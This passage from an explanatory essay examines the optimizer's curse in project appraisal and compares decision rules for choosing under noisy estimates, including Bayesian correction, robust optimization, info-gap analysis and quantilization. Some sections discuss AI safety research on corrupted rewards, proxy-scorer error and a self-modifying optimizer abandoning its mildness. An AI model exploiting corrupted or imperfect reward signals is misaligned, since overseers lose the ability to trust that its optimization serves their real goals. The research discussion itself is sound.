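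Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that the first of these arguments is invalid, because even if the errors average zero across all proposed projects, they won't among the projects that governments choose. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects proposed for Sweden's national plan and treated the official costs and benefits as true. They then added random errors and picked the 100 projects with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%. When the standard deviation was 50%, the overruns and shortfalls averaged about 30%.

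Two simplifications affect these figures in opposite directions. The official estimates already contain errors, so they probably vary more than the true values, which would make the best projects stand out too clearly and the simulated disappointment too small. The simulation also chooses projects entirely by estimated benefits and costs, which makes the disappointment too large, because real governments respond to politics and regional interests as well. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite studies in which cost-benefit ratios had little or no influence on decisions. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, but say an average overrun can't prove it.

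Other researchers emphasize honest optimism. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a *planning fallacy*, in which people focus on the details of their own plan and overlook how similar plans turned out. Bratvold and colleagues think the planning fallacy and deception are both likely causes of the poor oil forecasts.

Optimism can also come from the method of forecasting. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of costing $100 million and a 40% chance of costing $150 million. An engineer who reports the most likely cost will say $100 million, but the average cost is $120 million. Ascher (1993) found that World Bank appraisals often failed to account for surprises being more likely to lower a project's return than to raise it.

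In Eric van den Steen's 2004 theory of "rational overoptimism", selection alone can make people look optimistic. He assumes that people honestly disagree about which plans will work, and that each person chooses the plan they think most likely to succeed. Suppose every plan has a 50% chance of success, but a manager is equally likely to believe that a given plan's chance is 40% or 60%. A manager who picks the better-looking of two plans will on average believe it has a 55% chance, and one who picks from five will on average believe 59%. Each manager will seem overoptimistic to colleagues, though none of them is optimistic about plans in general. A survey showing that managers are too confident about their own projects therefore doesn't prove that they are optimists. Asking them about projects that someone else chose for them would be a better test.

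### How could we tell them apart?

The most useful evidence would come from projects that nobody chose for their estimates. These include repairs that the law requires and the few projects that get built for unrelated reasons after losing the competition for funding. The table shows how estimates should compare with true values if only one explanation applied.

| | Chosen projects | Rejected projects | Mandatory projects |
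|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Too high | Slightly too low | About right |
| Optimism | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Deception | Too high | Too high | About right, if nobody has to win approval |

Selection makes rejected projects look slightly worse than they are because the errors have to average zero overall. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, and a government funds the top 10% of a long list, the funded projects are overestimated by 1.24 on average and the rejected ones are underestimated by 0.14.

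Eliasson and Fosgerau had no results for rejected projects, and the World Bank and Norwegian studies don't include any either. Without such results, it is very hard to separate selection from optimism. For example, the World Bank line predicts no disappointment at an appraised return of 10.5%. If staff estimates were unbiased, this should be the average true return of all the projects the Bank could have financed, and selection would explain the whole shortfall. But the Bank's records don't include that average, and if it was really 15%, the same line would mean that staff overestimated every project by about 5.7 points, in addition to random errors.

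The fitted line gives some evidence against one kind of deception, in which staff inflate weak projects just enough to pass the 10% minimum. If this had happened often, projects with appraised returns slightly above 10% should have been especially disappointing, but they seem to have been the least disappointing. This evidence is only suggestive because the line also depends on projects with much higher appraised returns.

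If selection causes disappointment, there should also be more of it where forecasts are noisier, and the World Bank data fit this fairly well. Agriculture and industry had the lowest slopes, as very noisy estimates would produce. After adjusting for region and other factors, transport projects had re-estimated returns about 7.6 points higher than agricultural projects with the same appraised return. Pohl and Mihaljek suggest that transport projects are simpler and less exposed to world markets.

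The Norwegian data don't show a similar pattern. Nesvold and Bratvold tested whether 16 features of a field could predict how wrong its forecast would be. These included the reservoir's complexity and the number of test wells, which should affect how accurately a company can forecast. None of their models had any predictive power. With only 71 fields, though, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Companies may also drill more test wells in fields that are harder to understand, which could hide any improvement in accuracy from the extra wells.

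A third prediction is that tougher competition leads to more disappointment. In a simulation with 4,610 candidate projects and errors of 40%, Eliasson and Fosgerau found that choosing the top 10% produced average cost overruns of almost 40%, and that overruns were larger when fewer projects were chosen. They present this as a general rule, but it has exceptions. If half the candidates are clearly good and half clearly bad, raising a low threshold can reduce the average disappointment by removing bad projects that passed because errors made them look good.

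Bratvold and colleagues found that production forecasts for Norwegian oil fields became more optimistic after oil prices fell. They suspect deception, because a field needs a higher forecast to win approval when oil is cheap. But selection would produce the same pattern even with honest forecasts, because when only fields with high forecasts are approved, more of those forecasts will be too high.

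The evidence for the price effect is also weak. Bratvold and colleagues compared prices with a smoothed curve of forecast errors, allowing for delays of zero to three years. Price explained 5% of the variation in the curve with no delay and 57% with a three-year delay. Slow trends can correlate by chance over two decades, and the best of four comparisons tends to overstate the relationship.

Selection can't explain everything about the Norwegian forecasts, though. If the companies' ranges had been the right width and selection had made the forecasts too high, fewer than 10% of fields should have beaten their high estimates. In the study of 32 fields, 10% did so, even though production was generally far below forecast. In the larger study, only about half the fields would have landed within the ranges after four years even if the average shortfall had been corrected. So the ranges were too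 narrow as well as too high. (Early government guidelines didn't define "low" and "high" exactly, which may account for some of this.)

### Do reference classes help?

In *reference-class forecasting*, a planner adjusts a new forecast by how much the results of similar past projects differed from their forecasts. The planner doesn't need to know why those projects disappointed. If past railways cost 40% more than forecast on average, the planner adds 40% to the cost forecast for a new one. The range of past results also shows how uncertain the new forecast should be.

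Nesvold and Bratvold tested a simple version on the 71 Norwegian fields. For each field, they averaged the production histories of 19 abandoned fields, giving more weight to those of similar size, and scaled the average curve to the field's expected total production. They multiplied the result by 0.4 and 1.6 to get low and high estimates. The method took far less work than the companies' detailed geological models but forecast early production much better. Actual production nearly equaled the forecast on average, and the ranges contained about the right share of results.

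The method still used the company's own estimate of how much oil the field would eventually produce, so it mainly corrected how fast production would rise. A second approach multiplied the company's average forecast by a factor estimated from other fields, generally between 0.7 and 0.9 for the second to fifth years of production. It did only slightly better than the reference curve. The companies' detailed low and high estimates added almost nothing.

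A correction based on the past can fail when conditions change. When Nesvold and Bratvold estimated their correction factors from fields that began producing by 2013 and applied them to later fields, the corrected forecasts were still well above actual production. Promoters may also adapt to the correction. If a city knows that the government will add 40% to its cost estimate, it has a reason to submit a lower estimate.

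Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same percentage correction to every project makes the budget more realistic but doesn't change which projects have the highest ratios of benefits to costs. It can change the ranking by net value, however. Suppose an oil company can choose only one of two fields:

| | Forecast revenue | Cost | Forecast net value | Net value with revenue 20% lower |
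|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Field B | $60 million | $25 million | $35 million | $23 million |

Field A looks better at first, but field B is better after the correction because it relies less on the inflated revenue forecast.

Correcting different kinds of project by different amounts can also change how they rank. By Pohl and Mihaljek's figures, a transport project with an appraised return of 20% should have a re-estimated return about 3 points higher than an agricultural project in the same region with an appraised return of 30%. Schuyler and Nieman proposed in 2007 that oil companies make corrections of this general kind across a whole portfolio, using the spread of values among their projects to shrink each estimate. This works well only if a company knows how large its errors are, and the Norwegian ranges suggest that oil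 companies often underestimate them.

### Would the second-ranked project have been better?

Most of this research measures disappointment. To measure regret, or how much is really lost by optimizing mildly, researchers would also need to know what the rejected project would have delivered, because a railway that costs twice its forecast may still have been the best option available.

The World Bank line compares approved projects with different appraised returns, so we can use it to roughly estimate the loss from choosing a lower-ranked project. If a lender funds a project with an appraised return of 20% instead of one with 30%, the modeled loss is 10 percentage points, but the average loss estimated from the line is only 4.4. The estimate is about 2 points in agriculture and almost 7 in transport. The slope is positive in every sector, so choosing the lower-ranked project still reduces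 returns on average.

We can't rely on these figures too heavily. The Bank may have approved some projects with low appraised returns because staff knew of other advantages, which would make the slope flatter than it would be among all proposals. Appraisals also became more optimistic during the 1970s, and a shared error like this flattens the slope, as it did with the drilling plans. Either effect would make the true cost of taking the lower-ranked project higher than 4.4 points. The cost could be lower if the re-estimates repeat mistakes from the original appraisals.

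We also have little evidence about projects with exceptionally high estimates, where the response curve is most likely to turn down. Only about 8% of the World Bank projects had an appraised or re-estimated return above 40%, and re-estimated returns varied especially widely among projects with very high appraised returns. We can't infer what happens on average from the Indian seed project alone.

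The evidence reasonably supports using the estimates in some way. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations, the 100 chosen projects had a much higher average benefit-cost ratio than projects picked at random, even when the errors were large. Little and Mirrlees (1991), in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On*, argue that the World Bank's results are consistent with appraisal being very valuable. But random choice is a low standard that a mild optimizer would also beat.

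Eliasson and Fosgerau also claim to prove that a stricter threshold always improves the average chosen project. Denrell and colleagues used a model to show that this isn't true if errors have very heavy tails. To find out whether this happens with real projects, a funder could choose at random among its highest-ranked proposals for several years and compare the results by rank.

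## Is it better to correct the model and maximize, or to optimize mildly?

A funder that ran such an experiment for long enough would know its response curve and could pick the proposals with the highest expected value. Most people have to choose with less information. They can correct their estimates as well as possible and pick the option with the highest one, maximize a cautious lower bound instead, look for the safest way to meet a goal, or limit how often they pick any one option, as a quantilizer does.

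### The case for correcting and maximizing

Suppose a chooser has used everything they know about the errors to correct the estimates, so that each corrected estimate is the option's expected value. The expected value of a random draw is then a weighted average of those estimates, which can't be higher than the highest of them. If three options have expected values of 9, 7 and 5, drawing one with equal probability gives an expected value of 7. Anyone who still prefers to draw at random must believe something about the options that they left out of the estimates. *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research program AI Safety Camp, therefore concludes that maximizing is always optimal for someone with well-calibrated beliefs.

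Correcting the estimates can also reveal good options that a mild optimizer would miss. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a case where true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every estimate is either 10 too high or 10 too low. An option with an estimate of 10.2 is almost certainly worth 0.2, while one with an estimate of −8.5 is almost certainly worth 1.5. Someone who knows about the error picks the second option. Argmax picks the first, and so does a quantilizer that keeps only the top half of these two options.

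Even a slight suspicion that some estimates are wrong can be enough for maximizing to beat quantilizing. In the earlier example with 10,000 options, ten options have estimates of 1.1 but are worth nothing. A planner who saw a 10% chance that these estimates were mistakes would value those ten at 0.99 each and pick an option with an estimate just below 1. That is better than the best quantilizer, which averages 0.956.

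Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues similarly against cautious rules in *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart*. He says that anyone who recommends such a rule needs a good reason to think it will work. They could include that reason in the estimates, then weigh the benefit of caution against other possible gains. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he argues that ordinary maximizing can work well if we account for all our uncertainty and knowledge, but accepts that it will still go wrong if we overlook a key variable.

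### What if the beliefs are wrong?

Abram Demski once thought that Bayesian correction solved regressional Goodhart, but he changed his mind in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The strongest guarantees for Bayesian methods usually assume *realizability*, which means that one of the chooser's hypotheses is true. But the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses a person or program can write down. If no hypothesis includes the real cause of an error, the chooser can keep overestimating even after seeing many estimates turn out too high.

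Demski thinks adjusting estimates until they match results on average is a better remedy than relying on a prior. But this works only for the kinds of estimate the chooser has seen many times, so it gives little protection against an unusually high estimate.

Considering more hypotheses doesn't necessarily make a maximizer cautious either. Suppose a charity has two equally likely theories of what people need. For each theory, it has a plan that is worth 10 if that theory is right and nothing if the other is. A compromise is worth 4 under both. Each single-theory plan has an expected value of 5, so a maximizer gambles on one of them rather than choosing the compromise. Armstrong replies that real losses are often steeper. If the wrong plan did 10 units of harm, each gamble would have an expected value of zero and the maximizer would choose the compromise.

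According to *AISC team report*, maximizing with imperfect beliefs recreates the original problem, because the corrected estimate is itself an imperfect score. The team hoped the correction would at least leave smaller errors to exploit. They doubted that modeling the correction's own errors would help, since the first correction should already include everything the chooser knows.

Everitt and colleagues prove that correcting the model and then maximizing can go badly when the chooser can't tell which estimates are wrong. Suppose a robot can go to any of ten rooms and stay there. It observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and is told that up to two of these are false. A Bayesian program works out which room is probably best and settles there. Suppose it chooses the room with an observed reward of 1.0. It would observe the same rewards, and so make the same choice, if that room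 really gave 0.1 and the room observed at 0.1 really gave 1.0. Its regret would then be 0.9. With n rooms that could be corrupt, the worst-case regret is 1 − 1/n, the same as for a program that maximizes observed reward.

The table compares the top room with a random choice among the top five.

| Rule | True reward if no room is corrupt | True reward if the top and bottom rooms are swapped |
|---|---|---|
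| Top room | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Random room from the top five | 0.80 | 0.62 |

If these are the only two possibilities, the random choice is better on average when the chance of a swap is above 28%. But a Bayesian who accounted for that chance would pick the room that gives 0.9 in both worlds. The random choice is useful when any room might be the bad one and the bad one tends to be whichever room the program ranks highest. The theorem is about the worst possible world and the Bayesian argument is about the average over worlds, so the two are compatible.

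Everitt and colleagues compare randomizing to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on average but very slow on some lists. Shuffling doesn't help if the list was already in random order, but it does help if someone deliberately chose an order that makes Quicksort slow.

Better evidence can remove the need for this precaution. The robot has trouble because it can learn about a room's reward only from inside that room. Suppose it can also get reports about each room from other rooms, and that only reports received in a corrupt room can be false. Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian program's average regret then falls to zero over time if each room's reward is observable from a room known to be safe, or from more than 2k rooms, where k is the maximum number of corrupt rooms. With two corrupt rooms, five reports are enough, because at least three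 must be right. A robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

### Maximizing a lower bound

Pessimistic methods rank options by how they would do if the estimates were too optimistic. One of them, *distributionally robust optimization*, considers every probability distribution within a certain distance of the one observed in past data. For each decision, it finds the distribution that gives the highest average cost, and it then picks the decision for which that worst-case cost is lowest.

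In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) measure disappointment by the probability that a decision's true average cost exceeds its predicted cost. They require this probability to shrink at roughly the rate e^(−rT) or faster as the number of observations T grows. The chooser sets r, with a higher r giving more protection. Anyone could meet the requirement by predicting absurdly high costs, so they look for the method that raises the predictions least. They prove that this method is distributionally robust optimization, with KL divergence as the measure of distance and r as the maximum distance.

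For small r, the method adds about √(2r) standard deviations to a decision's average cost. The table shows the effect on two decisions when r is 0.02, which adds 0.2 standard deviations.

| | Average cost in the data | Standard deviation | Cautious prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A | 100 | 40 | 108 |
| Decision B | 105 | 10 | 107 |

The method picks B. At this setting, every 100 additional observations divide the permitted chance of disappointment by about seven. But if the averages in the data are right, B costs 5 more than A.

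*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) describes a low true cost and a low chance of disappointment as directly competing goals. *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, 2020) sets a limit on that chance and looks for the lowest true cost possible within it. Under certain conditions, the best method is again distributionally robust optimization. This is a strong argument for using it when someone must stay within a budget, but someone who only wants the lowest average cost may have no reason to set such a limit.

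A simpler form of pessimism subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate. In the earlier example, option A had an estimate of 10 with an error of 3, and option B had an estimate of 8 with an error of 1. Their lower bounds are 4 and 6, so the pessimist picks B, as the Bayesian did, but doesn't need a prior to do so.

Pessimism and shrinkage disagree about low estimates, though. Suppose two projects both have an estimate of 3, but one estimate is exact and the other has an error of 3. With the same prior as before, the uncertain project is worth 4.4 on average, because its low estimate may be due to bad luck. The pessimist still picks the project that is certainly worth 3. A penalty for unfamiliar options has the same drawback, since some unfamiliar options are better than they look.

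Some loss is unavoidable when the only guide is an imperfect scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method of choosing a language model's output, there is a case in which it falls short of the goal by at least

¼ × √coverage × ε.

With the earlier figures, a coverage number of 20 and a scorer error ε of 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pessimistic rule needs no prior over which outputs the scorer misjudges, and it comes within a constant factor of this limit when its strength is set correctly. A Bayesian method therefore can't improve on it by much in the worst case.

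### Choosing the safest way to meet a goal

Ben-Haim asks where the Bayesian's probability distributions are supposed to come from. His alternative, *info-gap* analysis, starts with a goal and finds the option that would still meet it under the widest range of errors. An option's *robustness* is

(estimate − goal) ÷ error scale,

where the error scale says how uncertain this estimate is compared with the others. The choice depends on the goal, as the two projects show.

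| Goal | Robustness of A (10, scale 3) | Robustness of B (8, scale 1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | B |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either |
| 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |

Someone whose goal is the full estimate of 10 has a robustness of zero, because any shortfall would mean failure. A lower goal leaves more room for error.

Ben-Haim proves that the most robust option is also the most likely to meet the goal under a condition he calls *coherence*. This condition holds, for example, when each option's true value follows a bell curve centered on its estimate, with a standard deviation proportional to its error scale. The chooser then needs to know only that A's error scale is three times B's. The choice would be the same if both scales were twice as large as expected.

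Centering the curves on the estimates leaves out the optimizer's curse. With the earlier prior, A has only a 28% chance of reaching a goal of 7.5, while B has a 46% chance, so the info-gap choice of A is wrong. Using corrected estimates would fix this but would again require a prior.

Info-gap analysis also doesn't support choosing at random. In Ben-Haim's formula, the robustness of a random mix of options is a weighted average of the robustness of each option, so the mix can never be more robust than its most robust option.

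### When does quantilizing give the best guarantee?

Pessimism and info-gap analysis need some idea of how wrong each estimate could be. A quantilizer doesn't need this if actions drawn from its base distribution do little harm on average. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

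They suggest setting q according to how much risk is acceptable. If a charity's overestimates average $400 when its staff choose plans normally, and it can accept an average of $4,000, it can set q to 10%. If better estimates reduced the $400 to $200, it could set q to 5%. Demski likes that the chooser optimizes harder only when there is evidence that it is safe.

In *When to use quantilization*, Carey compares the value that different rules can guarantee. The answer depends on what the estimates might leave out.

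| Hidden benefits | Hidden harms | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any size, but with a known average under the base distribution | A quantilizer |
| Any size | Limited for every option | Argmax or copying the base distribution, depending on the figures |
| Any size | Any size | Copying the base distribution |

If no plan can do more than $20,000 of hidden harm, argmax guarantees at least $80,000 in the charity's five-plan example. Copying the staff guarantees $47,400 if hidden effects cost them at most $400 on average. If the limit on harm were $60,000, argmax would guarantee only $40,000, and copying would be better.

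Even in the first row of the table, the best q may be so small that the quantilizer acts like argmax, or so large that it copies the staff. For each q, the guaranteed value is the average estimate minus the average hidden harm divided by q. These are the best settings for the charity:

| Average hidden harm of staff choices | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2% (always plan A) | $90,000 |
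| $800 | 6% | $73,300 |
| $2,000 | 14% | $62,900 |
| $5,000 | 40% | $47,000 |
| $10,000 | 100% (copy the staff) | $37,800 |

Quantilizing is therefore most useful when ordinary choices are fairly safe and some fairly common options have much higher estimates than the rest. If all the estimates were nearly equal, optimizing would add risk for almost no gain.

Carey thinks a fully autonomous AI system could cause enormous hidden benefits or harms, so the only guarantee for such a system would come from imitating people. A quantilizer might suit narrower tasks, if a small improvement on human performance is enough and people can express everything important through the estimates or their own behavior. The quantilizer must also not make rare but very valuable outcomes less common. Carey considers it an open question whether any important tasks meet these conditions.

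### Objections to mild optimization

Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because its user can adjust how strongly it optimizes. Stronger optimization seems to improve the results until they fail, perhaps suddenly. This could happen with the planner's list. Lowering q from 20% to 4.5% raises the average true value from 0.90 to 0.956, while the chance of picking a bad option rises from 0.5% to 2.2%. A planner who made 20 choices at 4.5% would have a 64% chance of never picking a bad option, and might then lower q further. At 0.1%, every choice would be bad.

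Other methods have similar settings. A pessimist has to choose how many standard deviations to subtract, and a Bayesian who assumes that the estimates are less noisy will rely on them more. The quantilizer's setting, q, has the advantage of a known limit on harm, so its user can choose it before seeing any results. But calculating that limit requires knowing the average harm under the base distribution, which is hard to measure when serious mistakes are as rare as on the planner's list.

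Demski and Garrabrant also point out that a quantilizer that modifies itself or builds another program has no special reason to preserve its own mildness. If people rarely build dangerous programs, the limit on harm keeps the risk of building one small in any single choice, but not over many choices.

Another objection is that mild optimization only weakens the bias from selection, so it can't solve the problem unless something limits how large the errors become. Some bias does remain. In the bell-curve example with a slope of one half, the average disappointment is 2.29 for argmax with 1,000 options and 1.24 for a 10% quantilizer. But with a million options, argmax's disappointment grows to 3.4, while the quantilizer's stays at about 1.24. For a fixed q and base distribution, a longer search doesn't raise the limit on the quantilizer's average disappointment.

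Removing disappointment would be the wrong goal anyway, because it doesn't necessarily change which option is chosen. Mild optimization has to be justified by the true value it yields, and in this example argmax yields more.

Some critics also doubt that a rule can be mild enough to be safe and still do better than choosing at random. The quantilizer in this example gets a true value of 1.24, compared with zero for a random pick, so a mild rule can keep some of the benefit of optimizing. But the errors in this example follow a bell curve, which is not the dangerous case.

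### Which method suits the available information?

Each method relies on a different kind of knowledge.

| Method | What the chooser needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and maximize | A prior and the size of each option's error | Mistakes that the model leaves out |
| Maximize a lower bound | How wrong each estimate could plausibly be | Passes over good but uncertain options |
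| Info-gap analysis | A goal and the relative sizes of the errors | Leaves out the bias from selection |
| Quantilize | A base distribution that does little harm on average | Gives up sound high estimates along with bad ones |

A chooser can correct the model and also optimize mildly. The quantilizer's limit on harm holds however it ranks the options, so ranking them by corrected estimates keeps the limit and should lead to better choices.

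Correcting the estimates and maximizing is usually better when there are plenty of true outcomes to learn from, including outcomes for high-scoring options. The outcomes show where the response curve peaks, even if its shape is complicated. In one example from the *AISC team report*, errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, so the curve rises and falls several times. A full correction can find the highest point, but no single value of q can select it. With only a few outcomes, tuning one setting of a mild optimizer, as HedgeTune does, may be more reliable than estimating a whole curve.

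Outcomes for ordinary options don't show how accurate the highest estimates are. A reasonable compromise is to correct the estimates, exclude any option that scores higher than everything tested, and maximize over the rest. If the planner tested 100 random options and found no mistakes, the highest tested estimate would be about 0.99. Picking the remaining option with the highest estimate would then give a true value of about 0.99, more than any quantilizer would get. This would fail if there were rare mistakes within the tested range.

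Without data on true outcomes, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If losses are limited, a rough prior is usually enough, especially if other reasonable priors lead to the same option. If a mistake could do serious harm and people's usual choices have a good safety record, quantilizing or copying those choices is easier to justify. Someone with neither outcome data nor a safe base distribution can't get a useful guarantee from any of these methods, and would do better to run a small trial before committing to an option.
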